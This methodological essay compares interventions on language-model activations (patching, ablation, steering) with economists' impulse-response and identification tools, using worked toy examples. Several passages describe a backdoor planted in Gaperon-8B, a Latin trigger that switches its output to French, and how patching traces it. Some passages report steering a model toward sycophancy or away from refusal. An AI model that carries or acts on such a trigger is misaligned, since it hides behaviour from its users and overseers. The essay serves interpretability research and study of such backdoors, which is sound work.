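# Where and when to intervene in autoregressive models to trace a concept's effects

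## Language models as time series, and what an intervention changes

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, which is added to the input for the next step. Inside the network, the text is represented as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often study how these models work by changing some activations and observing how the output changes. If the chosen activations seem to represent a concept, such as the French language or the past tense, the experiment tests how that concept affects the text that follows.

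Economists have much the same problem. When a central bank unexpectedly raises its interest rate, output, unemployment and prices respond over the following months and years, partly through their effects on one another. In both cases, each step in a sequence depends on earlier steps, and the question is how a disturbance at one step affects later ones. Since 1980, macroeconomists have developed detailed methods for answering it.

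### The grid of positions and layers

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, can be pictured as a grid. Each column is a position, the place of one token in the sequence, and serves as a time step. Each row is a layer, one stage of computation. Each cell of the grid is called a site, and the site at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ holds a vector $h_t^{(\ell)}$. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

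Layers do not overwrite the vector they receive. They add to it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta_{t}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{t}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. The feed-forward part of a layer processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, and position $t$ can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the last position into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

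Attention uses two further vectors at each position. The key governs how strongly later positions draw on that position, and the value is what they receive from it. Since later tokens can't alter earlier positions, software usually stores the keys and values and reuses them at every generation step. A change that the experimenter makes once at position $t$ therefore stays in the stored keys and values of the layers above and keeps influencing later tokens. Software that instead recomputes the whole text at each step loses the change without warning unless the experimenter reapplies it every time.

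Now suppose someone changes the vector at position $t$ just after layer $\ell$ and leaves the text alone. The sites that can move are these:

| | position $t-1$ | position $t$ | position $t+1$ | position $t+2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer $\ell+2$ | same | can move | can move | can move |
| layer $\ell+1$ | same | can move | can move | can move |
| layer $\ell$ | same | **changed here** | same | same |
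| layer $\ell-1$ | same | same | same | same |

The change can reach any later position within one layer, because attention in layer $\ell+1$ can draw on position $t$ directly. The change can also pass through the tokens in between.

An activation that an intervention can change may change only slightly. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave models nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one of them, and trained a linear classifier to identify that sentence from a later, untouched token. Chance accuracy is 11.1%. In untrained networks with random weights, using an added vector eight times as long as a typical activation, the classifier scored 31.5% just after the list and 21.5% after 256 more tokens. The architecture alone can therefore carry some trace of a large disturbance to much later tokens. That trace may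 not affect the model's answers. In a 32-billion-parameter model early in its training, a similar classifier found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers stayed at chance.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that an added vector also decays across layers, with its trace along the added direction shrinking roughly exponentially over the layers that follow. If those layers ignored the vector, the residual stream would carry it unchanged to the last layer, so they must be adding something that partly cancels it.

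All this holds for a fixed text. When the model generates text, a change at position $t$ can also act by changing the next token. The new token enters at the bottom of column $t+1$ and can affect every site from position $t+1$ onward, including those at and below layer $\ell$. A change at the top layer can influence later text only in this way, since no attention remains above it. Effects through the token choice are also uneven across samples. Shifting a token's probability from 30% to 35% leaves most sampled texts exactly as they were and makes a few continue completely differently.

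### Patching, ablation and injection

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model by the activation from another run. Kulumba and colleagues, who credit the method to work by Vig and colleagues in 2020, offer a convenient case. The developers of Gaperon-8B planted a backdoor in it during training: three Latin words, nine tokens in all, switch its output from English to French. The experiment takes three passes:

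1. In the clean run the model processes English text followed by the Latin trigger, and the experimenter saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run random noise stands in for the trigger tokens, and the model goes back to English.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted one, except that at one chosen site the experimenter puts back the saved clean activation.

The outcome is a logit difference $LD$, the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. The size of the effect is the share of the lost difference that the patch brings back:

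$$\text{Recovery} = 100 \times \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run −2 and the patched run 1, recovery is 50%.

The results show information moving across the grid. Restoring the clean vectors at all the trigger positions recovered about 100% of the effect from layer 0 onward. Restoring only the last position recovered more of the effect at later layers, following an S-shaped curve that was steepest around layers 4 and 5. Across layers 3 to 7, attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) gather information about the trigger into the last position, so patching that position at earlier layers restores little of the effect.

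*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) gives the general reason why a patch at one position can fall short. Write $h$ for the vector at the patched position, $K$ for everything else that the remaining computation draws on, and $\psi(h;K)$ for the outcome. With primes for the corrupted run,

$$\psi(h';K') - \psi(h;K) = \big[\psi(h';K') - \psi(h;K')\big] + \big[\psi(h;K') - \psi(h;K)\big]$$

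A patch at one position measures the first bracket. Even a perfect patch leaves the second bracket, which comes from the corrupted surroundings, in place. In time-series terms, the system's state includes both the vector at that position and the stored keys and values of all earlier positions.

The experiment also runs in reverse: start from the clean run and put in a corrupted activation. Restoring tests whether a site is enough to bring the behaviour back, and the reverse tests whether the behaviour needs that site. Kulumba and colleagues call the reverse operation ablation, but the word more often means removing something outright, with no second run to supply a replacement. The experimenter might set a component's output to zero, or flatten a single direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which looks for a direction $d$ (of unit length) that separates one language from another,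 does the latter:

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)^{\top} d\big)\, d$$

This gives $h$ the same coordinate along $d$ as the reference point $\mu$ and leaves every perpendicular direction alone.

Injection, or steering, adds a vector of the experimenter's choosing. In the version that Rubin and colleagues use,

$$h_t^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_t^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, r_\ell\, \hat v$$

where $\hat v$ has length one, $r_\ell$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and $\alpha$ is the strength, so that $\alpha = 4$ adds a vector four times as long as a typical activation. Their recipe for a concept direction is simple. Take the model's average activation on the word in "Here is a word: c", subtract the same average over 99 other words, and rescale. The experimenter can inject at one position, across a sentence, or, as in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), at the newest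 position at every generation step.

Patching uses an activation that the model really produced, but that activation carries over everything that differed between the two runs. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) notes that replacing the full state at a position shows where something important sits, but not which feature of the state matters. Injection changes the activation along only one direction, but may result in an activation that no actual text would produce.

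### How economists describe a shock and its effects

The standard example comes from American data since the Second World War. After an unexpected rise in the central bank's interest rate, GDP falls for several quarters and starts to rise again only after six. The price level hardly moves for those six quarters and then starts to fall. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences used these results in *The art of distinguishing between cause and effect in the macroeconomy* (2011) to explain why Christopher Sims shared that year's economics prize.

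Sims's 1980 article "Macroeconomics and Reality" introduced the vector autoregression, or VAR, a model that predicts several variables from their own recent past values:

$$y_t = c + A_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + A_p y_{t-p} + u_t$$

*Vector Autoregressions* (Stock and Watson, 2001) works through an example in which $y_t$ holds US inflation, unemployment and the interest rate for one quarter, and the model predicts $y_t$ linearly from the previous four quarters. A language model also predicts each token from earlier ones, but the prediction is nonlinear and can use as many earlier tokens as the context holds.

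The leftover $u_t$ is the innovation, the part of each variable that the past values of all the variables do not predict. The innovation in the interest rate may combine a surprise decision by the central bank with the bank's response to an unexpected change in unemployment in the same quarter, so it is not necessarily a structural shock, which is an unpredicted change with one distinct cause. Ramey (2016), in *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation*, requires a structural shock to be independent of the other current and past variables in the model, uncorrelated with the other shocks, and either unanticipated or news about the future. She adds that Sims equated innovations with shocks in 1980. The two are usually related by $u_t = H\varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ contains the structural shocks. Each column of $H$ is an impact vector, which lists how much every variable moves when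 one shock arrives. The data alone do not determine $H$, so economists add further assumptions, a step they call identification.

Given a shock, the impulse response is the average change it makes in an outcome at each later step. Jordà and Taylor (2024), in *Local Projections*, write it as a difference between two expectations,

$$R(h,\delta) = E[y_{t+h} \mid s_t = s_0+\delta;\, x_t] - E[y_{t+h} \mid s_t = s_0;\, x_t]$$

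where $s_t$ is the intervention, $\delta$ its size, $x_t$ the history so far and $h$ the horizon, the number of steps between the intervention and the outcome. If each period's value is 0.8 times the last one plus the shock, a shock of size 1 has a response of $0.8^h$, which is 0.51 after three steps.

A VAR computes the later responses by iterating its one-step equation. Jordà's *Estimation and Inference of Impulse Responses by Local Projections* (2005) instead proposed a separate regression for each horizon, of the outcome at that horizon on the shock. *Local Projections or VARs?* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2025) shows that with enough data and enough lags the two methods estimate the same impulse responses, and that the choice between them doesn't affect identification.

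### What the experimenter can do and the economist mostly cannot

Economists can't assign interest rates to countries at random or rerun a year with a different rate. They have to find shocks in the historical record, and their estimates can depend heavily on how they do it. Stock and Watson used the same data to estimate the effect of a surprise one-point rise in interest rates under two assumptions. When they assumed that the central bank reacts to past inflation and unemployment, the estimated rise in unemployment was about 0.2 points, mostly in the third year. When they assumed that it reacts to forecasts, unemployment rose by an estimated 0.5 points within a year.

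In a language model, the experimenter sets the shock directly, so no regression is needed to estimate its effect. The experimenter can run the same text through the same weights twice, once with the change and once without, and the difference at any later site is the effect of that change on that text. Reruns do not always match exactly. In Rubin and colleagues' random-network experiment, some of the saved activations did not reproduce within the tolerance they had set. If the model then generates its own continuation, sampling makes the result random, and the effect is again an average over many runs.

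Two difficulties remain. The first is that a language model is not linear. In a linear model, as Jordà and Taylor explain, responses scale with the size of the shock, are equal and opposite for positive and negative shocks, and do not depend on recent history. An experimenter can't count on any of these properties in a language model, so an exact effect measured on one text may be a poor guide to the effect on another. The second is that controlling the vector does not guarantee control over its meaning. The experimenter knows exactly which numbers changed, but not whether the change captured all of the concept and nothing else, which is another form of the identification problem.

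As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply the full econometric toolkit to interventions on a language model's activations. The parallels between position and time, or between an injected vector and a structural shock, are therefore inferences from the two fields' definitions. The closest work is *Universal Response* (2024), which applies weak perturbations to the residual stream at a single token in three models and measures the response at other tokens, but does not use econometric tools. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tracks how the effect of a different prompt fades along a shared continuation, but it changes the text rather than the activations. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) opens with the question of where to intervene for a concept spread over a long answer, and takes its tools from the statistics of causal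 mediation.

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) borrows Granger causality from econometrics, which holds when the past of one series helps to predict another. For a prompt and the model's output, this condition is met at every step as long as the prompt is at all informative, and it concerns prediction, not intervention. Econometric work that uses neural models is further along. *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series* (2026) computes impulse responses from a neural autoregressive model of country data, and *Geometric Dynamics of Consumer Credit Cycles* (2025) derives an exact formula for how a disturbance at a past date changes the current prediction of an attention model of consumer credit.

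## Deciding which effect to measure

Suppose a researcher adds a vector for "French" to a model's activations at one word of an English story. The next word may become more likely to be French, the story may switch to French twenty words later, or every word may stay English while the activations at later words shift. The best site for one of these effects can be useless for another, so the researcher has to choose which effect to measure before choosing where to intervene. For instance, adding the vector at the top layer can change the next word but not the activations at later words of a fixed text.

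Written as an impulse response, the effect of adding strength $a$ in direction $v$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ is

$$R(k) = E\big[Y_{t+k} \mid h_t^{(\ell)} + a v;\; x_{\le t}\big] - E\big[Y_{t+k} \mid h_t^{(\ell)};\; x_{\le t}\big]$$

Here $x_{\le t}$ is the history, the tokens up to position $t$. The outcome $Y_{t+k}$ is whatever the researcher reads at position $t+k$, and the horizon $k$ counts tokens since the injection. Horizon 0 includes the prediction of the next token, because the model computes that prediction at position $t$. The formula does not specify what happens to the text after position $t$, which histories to use, what to read as $Y$, or how to measure the size of the injection.

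### Fixed text or free generation

To measure a fixed-text response, the researcher feeds the same later tokens to both runs (teacher forcing). To measure a free-generation response, the researcher lets the model write its own continuation in each run. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses fixed text, scoring the model's predictions along the correct answer, because this separates how a change spreads through the model from the randomness of sampling.

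A toy model shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose every token is either on-topic or off-topic, and the model looks only at the previous token. An on-topic token follows an on-topic one with probability 0.9 and an off-topic one with probability 0.1. A pulse, which is an injection at one position only, raises the chance that the next token is on-topic by 0.3. If $p_k$ is the chance that the token at horizon $k$ is on-topic, then under free generation

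$$p_{k+1} = 0.9\,p_k + 0.1\,(1-p_k) = 0.1 + 0.8\,p_k$$

The 0.1 is the same in the runs with and without the pulse, so it cancels. The gap between the runs is therefore multiplied by 0.8 with each token, and $R(k) = 0.3 \times 0.8^k$. With fixed text, both runs have the same previous token from horizon 1 onward. The toy model carries no other information forward, so the response is zero at those horizons.

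| Horizon $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Sum over all horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-generation response | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Fixed-text response | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

A real transformer behaves this way when the injection is at the top layer. When the injection is lower down, attention can carry a change past identical tokens, and the effect can be large. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond the Opening* by changing a token instead of an activation. In reasoning that small models had written for grade-school maths problems, they replaced only the first word, "Okay" or "Alright", with "To". Their design was a hybrid: they kept the next 199 tokens fixed, then let the model generate freely. In the smallest model, the remaining reasoning shrank from 1,461 tokens to 419 on average, where the toy model would predict no change. Accuracy fell only from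 88.6% to 86.3%, so the edit had not simply broken the reasoning. On coding problems, similar edits shortened the remaining text by only 5% to 13%.

Comparing the two conditions can also help explain patterns in free text. In *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model described 100 images in ten languages. The rate at which it mentioned objects that weren't in the image rose from 1.43% in the first third of the description to 6.55% in the last third. Early errors might be causing later ones, or late positions might be harder. The study therefore compares the model's activations during free generation with those when it receives a reference translation at every step, which keeps its own mistakes out of the input.

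A fixed-text response depends on which text the researcher fixes, such as the untouched model's continuation or a reference answer. If the injection makes French very likely, the altered model would almost never write an English continuation, so a response measured on English text describes a rare case.

### Potential outcomes over time

Statisticians define a causal effect as the difference between two potential outcomes, what would happen to a unit with a treatment and what would happen to it without. *Econometric analysis of potential outcomes time series* (Rambachan and Shephard, 2020) defines a potential outcome $Y_t(w_1,\dots,w_t)$ for every possible sequence of treatments up to time $t$. An economy goes through only one sequence, so the outcomes of the others are missing data, but a researcher can obtain them for a language model by rerunning it with those sequences. The framework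 assumes that outcomes can't depend on future treatments, which is true of a transformer.

Rambachan and Shephard point out that an impulse response is just a difference between two conditional averages. It measures a causal effect if, given the past, the treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. An injection whose timing and strength the researcher sets in advance meets this condition. Comparing texts where the activation happened to lie further along $v$ with texts where it didn't fails to meet it, because the texts also differ in other ways.

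Changing the treatment at one time leaves open what the later treatments should be. Carlson and Shephard (2026), in *When are time series predictions causal?*, distinguish a total effect from a direct one. Leaving out the shared past, at horizon 1 these are

$$\text{total} = Y_{t+1}\big(a, A_{t+1}(a)\big) - Y_{t+1}\big(a', A_{t+1}(a')\big)$$

$$\text{direct} = Y_{t+1}\big(a, A_{t+1}\big) - Y_{t+1}\big(a', A_{t+1}\big)$$

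where $a$ and $a'$ are two possible treatments at time $t$, $A_{t+1}(a)$ is the next treatment that would follow from $a$, and $A_{t+1}$ is the one that actually followed.

To apply this to a language model, we take a step that neither paper makes and treat the injection as the treatment at position $t$ and the tokens sampled afterwards as the later treatments. Carlson and Shephard let each treatment depend on the history and a fresh random draw, which is also how a sampling rule picks a token. The total effect is then the free-generation response, and the direct effect is the fixed-text response along the text the model actually wrote. "Direct" is a loose word here because a fixed-text response still includes influence that travels through the activations of the tokens in between.

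The impulse responses that economists usually report are total effects. After a surprise rise in interest rates, the central bank goes on reacting to the economy, and the response includes those reactions. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects from Observational Time Series*, likewise define their target effect by shifting the treatment once, holding everything before it fixed, and letting later treatments respond. They note that holding later treatments fixed generally gives a different number. The free-generation response is therefore the closer counterpart of an impulse response. The fixed-text response measures only what the model's internal state carries forward when the text can't carry the effect.

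### Dependence on history, sign and size

In a linear model, one curve describes the response to every shock. For nonlinear models, *Impulse response analysis in nonlinear multivariate models* (Koop, Pesaran and Potter, 1996) introduced the generalized impulse response, which is the expected outcome given the history and a particular shock, minus the expected outcome given the history alone. *Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions* (Potter, 1998) shows that, with a single variable, the response can depend on the shock's size, its sign and the history before it.

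The toy model has all three kinds of dependence when the injection acts on logits, as it does near the top of a transformer. Suppose the injection multiplies the odds of an on-topic token by 6.

- After an off-topic token, the odds go from 1:9 to 6:9, so the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4. This is the pulse of 0.3 from before.
- After an on-topic token, the odds go from 9:1 to 54:1, and the probability rises by only 0.08.
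- Reversing the sign after an off-topic token lowers the probability by 0.08, not 0.3.
- Doubling the strength after an off-topic token multiplies the odds by 36 and raises the probability by 0.7, more than twice as much.

If half the prompts end on-topic and half off-topic, the average response at horizon 0 is 0.19, which is wrong for every prompt. In Carlson and Shephard's terms, the ordinary impulse response is an average treatment effect, and the generalized impulse response is the effect given a particular history. A researcher needs the response for a particular sentence to support a claim about how a model processes that sentence, and an average over a stated set of prompts to support a claim about what a concept does in general. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) similarly hold, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, that patching results apply only to the distribution of prompts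 in the experiment.

A compromise is to average within groups. *More Potent Monetary Policy?* (2007), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, simulates the economy from each history with and without the shock, using the same random draws, and averages the difference over 1,000 sets of draws. It then averages the results over all the histories in each regime of the model to get one response per regime. For a language model, the groups could be prompts where the concept is already present and prompts where it is absent.

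Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024) show in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* that a linear regression of later outcomes on an observed shock estimates a weighted average of causal effects, however nonlinear the system is. An injection is an observed shock, so a researcher who wants to summarize its effects in a single number should be able to use this result by randomly varying the injection's strength across prompts. However, the weights may not be the ones the researcher would have chosen.

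In a nonlinear system, the response also depends on the shocks that arrive after the intervention. Potter averages over these shocks instead of setting them to zero, partly because the path without shocks can be very sensitive to small changes in the model's parameters. Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, has a similar weakness. A small rise in a token's probability changes the greedy text only if it makes that token the most probable, and then the whole continuation may change. Greedy decoding also gives a single path, whereas the free-generation response is defined as an average.

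### What to read, and in what units

The outcome $Y$ can be a function of the quantity rather than the quantity itself. *Nonlinear Dynamic Structures* (Gallant, Rossi and Tauchen, 1993) compares the expected value of any chosen function of the later outcome with its baseline, so its method covers changes in spread as well as in level. In a language model, the usual candidates for $Y$ are a later activation, a token's probability and a judged property of the text.

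Later activations can be measured at every position without sampling, but a change in them may not affect what the model writes, as in Rubin and colleagues' experiment. Token probabilities are closer to behaviour, but the researcher has to know in advance which tokens express the concept and when they will appear. In one experiment, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) replaces the activations at the end of a line of verse ending in "dark" with those from the same line ending in "night". The model continues "and then she" with "saw a strange and eerie light". The rhyme is the sixth word of the continuation, so the probabilities for the first word would show little of the effect.

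The experimenter must also choose a scale for changes in probability. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) scores a patch by dividing the original answer's probability before the patch by its probability after, then subtracting one. A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 scores 17. A fall from 0.10 to 0.0056 would also score about 17, though it would rarely change the generated text.

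Judging the generated text is the most direct measure of what the model does, and it can contradict the probabilities. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) observes that most evaluations of steering use multiple-choice questions. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used both kinds of test on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the chosen injections moved the probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, against about 0.1 for random vectors of the same length. Raj then let the models answer 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour:

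| Behaviour | Negative injection | No injection | Positive injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy rose when the models were pushed toward it and fell when they were pushed away. Pushing toward or away from hallucination raised the hallucination score by the same amount, which suggests that any disturbance makes these models less accurate in free text. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

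Raj also had to drop 12 of the 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each never ended. All 12 came from one model under two kinds of injection. Yu and colleagues warn against adjusting for anything the treatment may have changed, and discarding runs because of what happened after the injection carries the same risk. Dropping the whole set, as Raj did, keeps the comparison balanced, but the average leaves out the prompts where the injection did the most damage. A researcher who keeps only fluent continuations, or only those that begin with a certain word, has the same problem on a larger scale.

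The effect can also be reported at one horizon, as a whole curve, or as the curve's sum. The sum is useful for measuring how much the text changes overall, and in the toy model it is 1.5 extra on-topic tokens. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) in effect uses a sum, because it measures how a patch changes the log-probability of a complete response, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. However, a sum hides timing, and early gains can cancel later losses. Measuring at a single horizon is risky when effects are concentrated at a few positions. Liu and colleagues compared next-token predictions along the same text after two different first words and found that 10% of positions accounted for about 69% to 82% of the total difference, so a measurement at one arbitrary position would probably miss most of it.

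The unit of the response matters most when comparing sites. Raj, like Rubin and colleagues, reports strength relative to the typical activation at that layer, which makes injections at different layers comparable in size. Injections of equal size can still move the concept by different amounts. Economists have the same problem with monetary shocks, which have no natural unit, and often divide the response by the shock's immediate effect on the interest rate. Here, one could divide by the immediate change in some measure of the concept. Suppose that in the toy model an injection of the same size at another layer raises the on-topic chance by 0.1 instead of 0.3. Its response per unit of injection is a third as large at every horizon. Both injections give $0.8^k$ per unit of concept change, so the layers differ in how easily an injection moves the concept, not in how long the effect lasts. The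 measure can't be the coordinate along $v$, because the injection changes that by definition, and the ratio is unreliable when the immediate change is close to zero.

### What the usual patching number measures

A typical patching experiment reports the recovery of one logit difference at the last position of a prompt. The choice of score can change the findings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied a task in which the small model GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name. Earlier work had identified two attention heads that make the right answer less likely. With swapped names in the corrupted prompt, the logit difference detected both heads, but the probability of the right answer detected only one, perhaps because a probability already near zero has little room to fall. Zhang and Nanda also consider the KL divergence,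 which measures how far the distribution of next tokens is from the one in the clean run. It registers any change in the predictions, including changes unrelated to the concept.

In terms of the formula, the usual patching number is a fixed-text response at a single horizon, which is the distance from the patched position to the end of the prompt. Researchers often repeat the patch at every position and layer and plot the results as a heat map. Because the outcome is always measured at the last position, each column has a different horizon. A weak effect at an early position can therefore mean that the concept isn't there, or that the effect fades before the end. In the toy model, which is an extreme case, a pulse has the same effect at every position where the preceding token is off-topic, yet a sweep over a fixed prompt would find an effect only at the last one. Measuring the outcome at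 the same distance after each patched position, or recording the whole curve, would avoid confusing an absent concept with a fading effect.

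## Separating the concept from what moves with it

Whatever outcome and horizon a researcher chooses, the injected vector may contain more than the intended concept. French texts may be more formal than the English texts they are compared with, or mention Paris more often. A vector built from those texts can represent formality and Paris as well as the language, and any of the three could produce the effect. Economists have the same problem when two variables jump in the same month, and they have several ways of dealing with it.

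### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose $x$ measures how strongly a concept is present at each step, and $y$ measures a correlate. They could be French and formality. They follow

$$x_t = 0.8\,x_{t-1} + u^x_t \qquad\qquad y_t = 0.3\,x_{t-1} + 0.5\,y_{t-1} + u^y_t$$

The innovations $u^x_t$ and $u^y_t$ each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. With enough data, a VAR recovers all of these numbers, but not the reason the two innovations tend to rise together.

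Perhaps a shock to $x$ also moves $y$ at once, by half as much, so that $u^x = \varepsilon^x$ and $u^y = 0.5\,\varepsilon^x + \varepsilon^y$. Or perhaps a shock to $y$ moves $x$ at once, so that $u^y = \varepsilon^y$ and $u^x = 0.5\,\varepsilon^y + \varepsilon^x$. If the shock that moves both variables has variance 1 and the other has variance 0.75, either explanation gives innovations with variance 1 and covariance 0.5. But they disagree about what a shock that raises $x$ by 1 does to $y$:

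| | Same step | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ may move $y$ at once | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.515 |
| $x$ may not move $y$ at once | 0 | 0.3 | 0.39 |

The later columns come from the equations above. For instance, 0.55 is 0.3 × 1 plus 0.5 × 0.5.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the data supply too few numbers. Scale every shock to variance 1 and let the columns of $H$ be the impact vectors. The covariance matrix of the innovations is then $\Sigma = HH^\top$. With two variables, $\Sigma$ contains three distinct numbers and $H$ contains four. With $n$ variables the shortfall is $n(n-1)/2$, which for the 4,096 coordinates of an activation in Gaperon-8B would be about 8.4 million. In the two-variable example, every matrix $H$ that fits makes the immediate response of $y$ to a unit $x$ shock equal to

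$$b = 0.5 + 0.866\tan\theta$$

for some angle $\theta$, and $b$ can therefore be any number at all. The rows of the table are the cases $\theta = 0°$ and $\theta = -30°$. As Katsouris (2024), in *Structural Analysis of Vector Autoregressive Models*, explains, the covariances fully determine the distribution of normally distributed innovations. Sets of shocks that differ only by a rotation are then observationally equivalent, which means that they imply exactly the same data.

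### What economists assume, and the nearest counterpart in a model

Economists choose among the candidates by adding an assumption from outside the data. Patching researchers already use matched prompts, which resemble one of the economists' remedies. The other parallels below are inferences from how the methods work, and no published experiment appears to test them.

The oldest remedy is a recursive ordering, in which each variable can respond immediately only to those listed before it. Each row of the table assumes one of the two possible orderings. A transformer's architecture already imposes an ordering, since a change can't reach earlier positions (because of causal masking) or lower layers. If an experimenter injects French at layer 5 and measured formality changes at layer 12, the influence ran from layer 5 to layer 12. This ordering helps only when the two concepts are at different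 sites. At a single site, both are patterns in the same vector, and the architecture doesn't order them.

With sign restrictions, the economist assumes less, stating only which way some variables should move after a shock and keeping every candidate consistent with those directions. In the example, suppose that neither shock pushes $x$ and $y$ in opposite directions, and that the $x$ shock moves $x$ more than it moves $y$. The immediate response $b$ must then lie between 0 and 0.5, and the response two steps later between 0.39 and 0.515. The two orderings give the ends of these ranges, so these assumptions determine each response only to within an interval.

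Uhlig (2005), in *What are the effects of monetary policy on output?*, restricted the direction in which prices, a measure of bank reserves and the federal funds rate could move after a monetary policy shock. He left the response of output unrestricted because that was the effect he wanted to estimate, and found that a monetary tightening had an ambiguous effect on output. Arias, Caldara and Rubio-Ramírez (2016), in *The Systematic Component of Monetary Policy in SVARs*, also left the response of output unrestricted, but placed their sign and zero restrictions on the equation that describes how the central bank sets policy. They found that output falls after a tightening, so restrictions that look harmless can decide the result.

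The counterpart in a language model would be to list what a French direction must do, such as raise the scores of common French words and lower those of English ones, without restricting the outcome under study. The researcher would then inject many directions that meet these conditions and report the range of responses. That range could be wide, because a few sign conditions would still allow a very large set of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

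An external instrument is a variable that moves with the shock of interest and is unrelated to the other shocks. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Causal Effects in Macroeconomics Using External Instruments* (Stock and Watson, 2018) describes instruments as external sources of as-if randomness. If the instrument has a covariance of 0.4 with $u^x$ and 0.08 with $u^y$, then $b$ is 0.08/0.4, or 0.2. The method fails if the instrument also affects $y$ by another route.

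Researchers can separate a concept from what moves with it by using matched prompt pairs, which differ in the concept and, as far as possible, in nothing else. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses such pairs to study how GPT-2 completes names. One prompt begins "Then, Mary and John went to the store", and its partner swaps the two names. Both prompts contain the same words, so any difference between the activations must come from the word order. Few concepts allow such a clean swap. Translating a prompt from English to French, for example, also changes the spelling, the word order and often the number of tokens.

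Economists also search the historical record for dated events that changed policy for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. Ramey's series of news about American defence spending is one such record. The nearest counterpart in a text is a point where something from outside introduces a concept that the earlier words gave no reason to expect, such as a sentence that the experimenter inserts at a random place. The Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B is an example. The event must be a surprise, and it must not change anything else at the same time. An inserted sentence usually fails the second condition because it also interrupts the text.

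The remaining remedies use statistical properties of the shocks. One uses periods when the $x$ shock becomes more variable while everything else stays the same. If the variance of $u^x$ rises by 1 in those periods, the covariance between $u^x$ and $u^y$ must rise by $b$ and the variance of $u^y$ by $b^2$. A rise of 0.2 in the covariance gives $b = 0.2$, which can be checked because the variance of $u^y$ should then rise by 0.04. Another remedy assumes that the shocks are independent and that at most one of them is normally distributed. In a linear system, the shocks are then the only set of independent combinations of the innovations, apart from changes of sign and scale.

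For a model, the counterpart would be to look for concepts in the statistics of recorded activations, without intervening. Sparse autoencoders, a popular method of this kind, express each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that such methods are likely to find features of the activations instead of the features the model uses in its computations.

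### Which remedies survive in a nonlinear system

Since language models are nonlinear, a remedy that depends on linearity may fail. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller worked out what several of these methods estimate when the system is nonlinear. The good news concerns shocks that the researcher observes directly. The weighted average of causal effects that a linear regression then estimates is

$$\beta_h = \int \omega(s)\, g_h'(s)\, ds, \qquad \omega(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbf{1}\{S \ge s\},\, S\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

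where $S$ is the shock, $g_h(s)$ is the average outcome $h$ steps after a shock of size $s$, and $g_h'(s)$ is the effect of making that shock slightly larger. The weights $\omega(s)$ are never negative and sum to one. If a larger shock always raises the outcome, the estimate is therefore positive too. Adding a squared term to the regression can destroy this guarantee.

The weights depend only on the distribution of the shock, so a researcher can calculate them before the experiment. If the researcher draws injection strengths evenly between $-a$ and $a$, the weight at strength $s$ is proportional to $a^2 - s^2$, and half of the total weight falls within about $0.35a$ of zero. The regression then mostly describes weak injections, even if the interesting behaviour appears only at high strength. If the researcher uses only two strengths, 0 and $a$, the regression gives the difference between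 the two average outcomes, divided by $a$.

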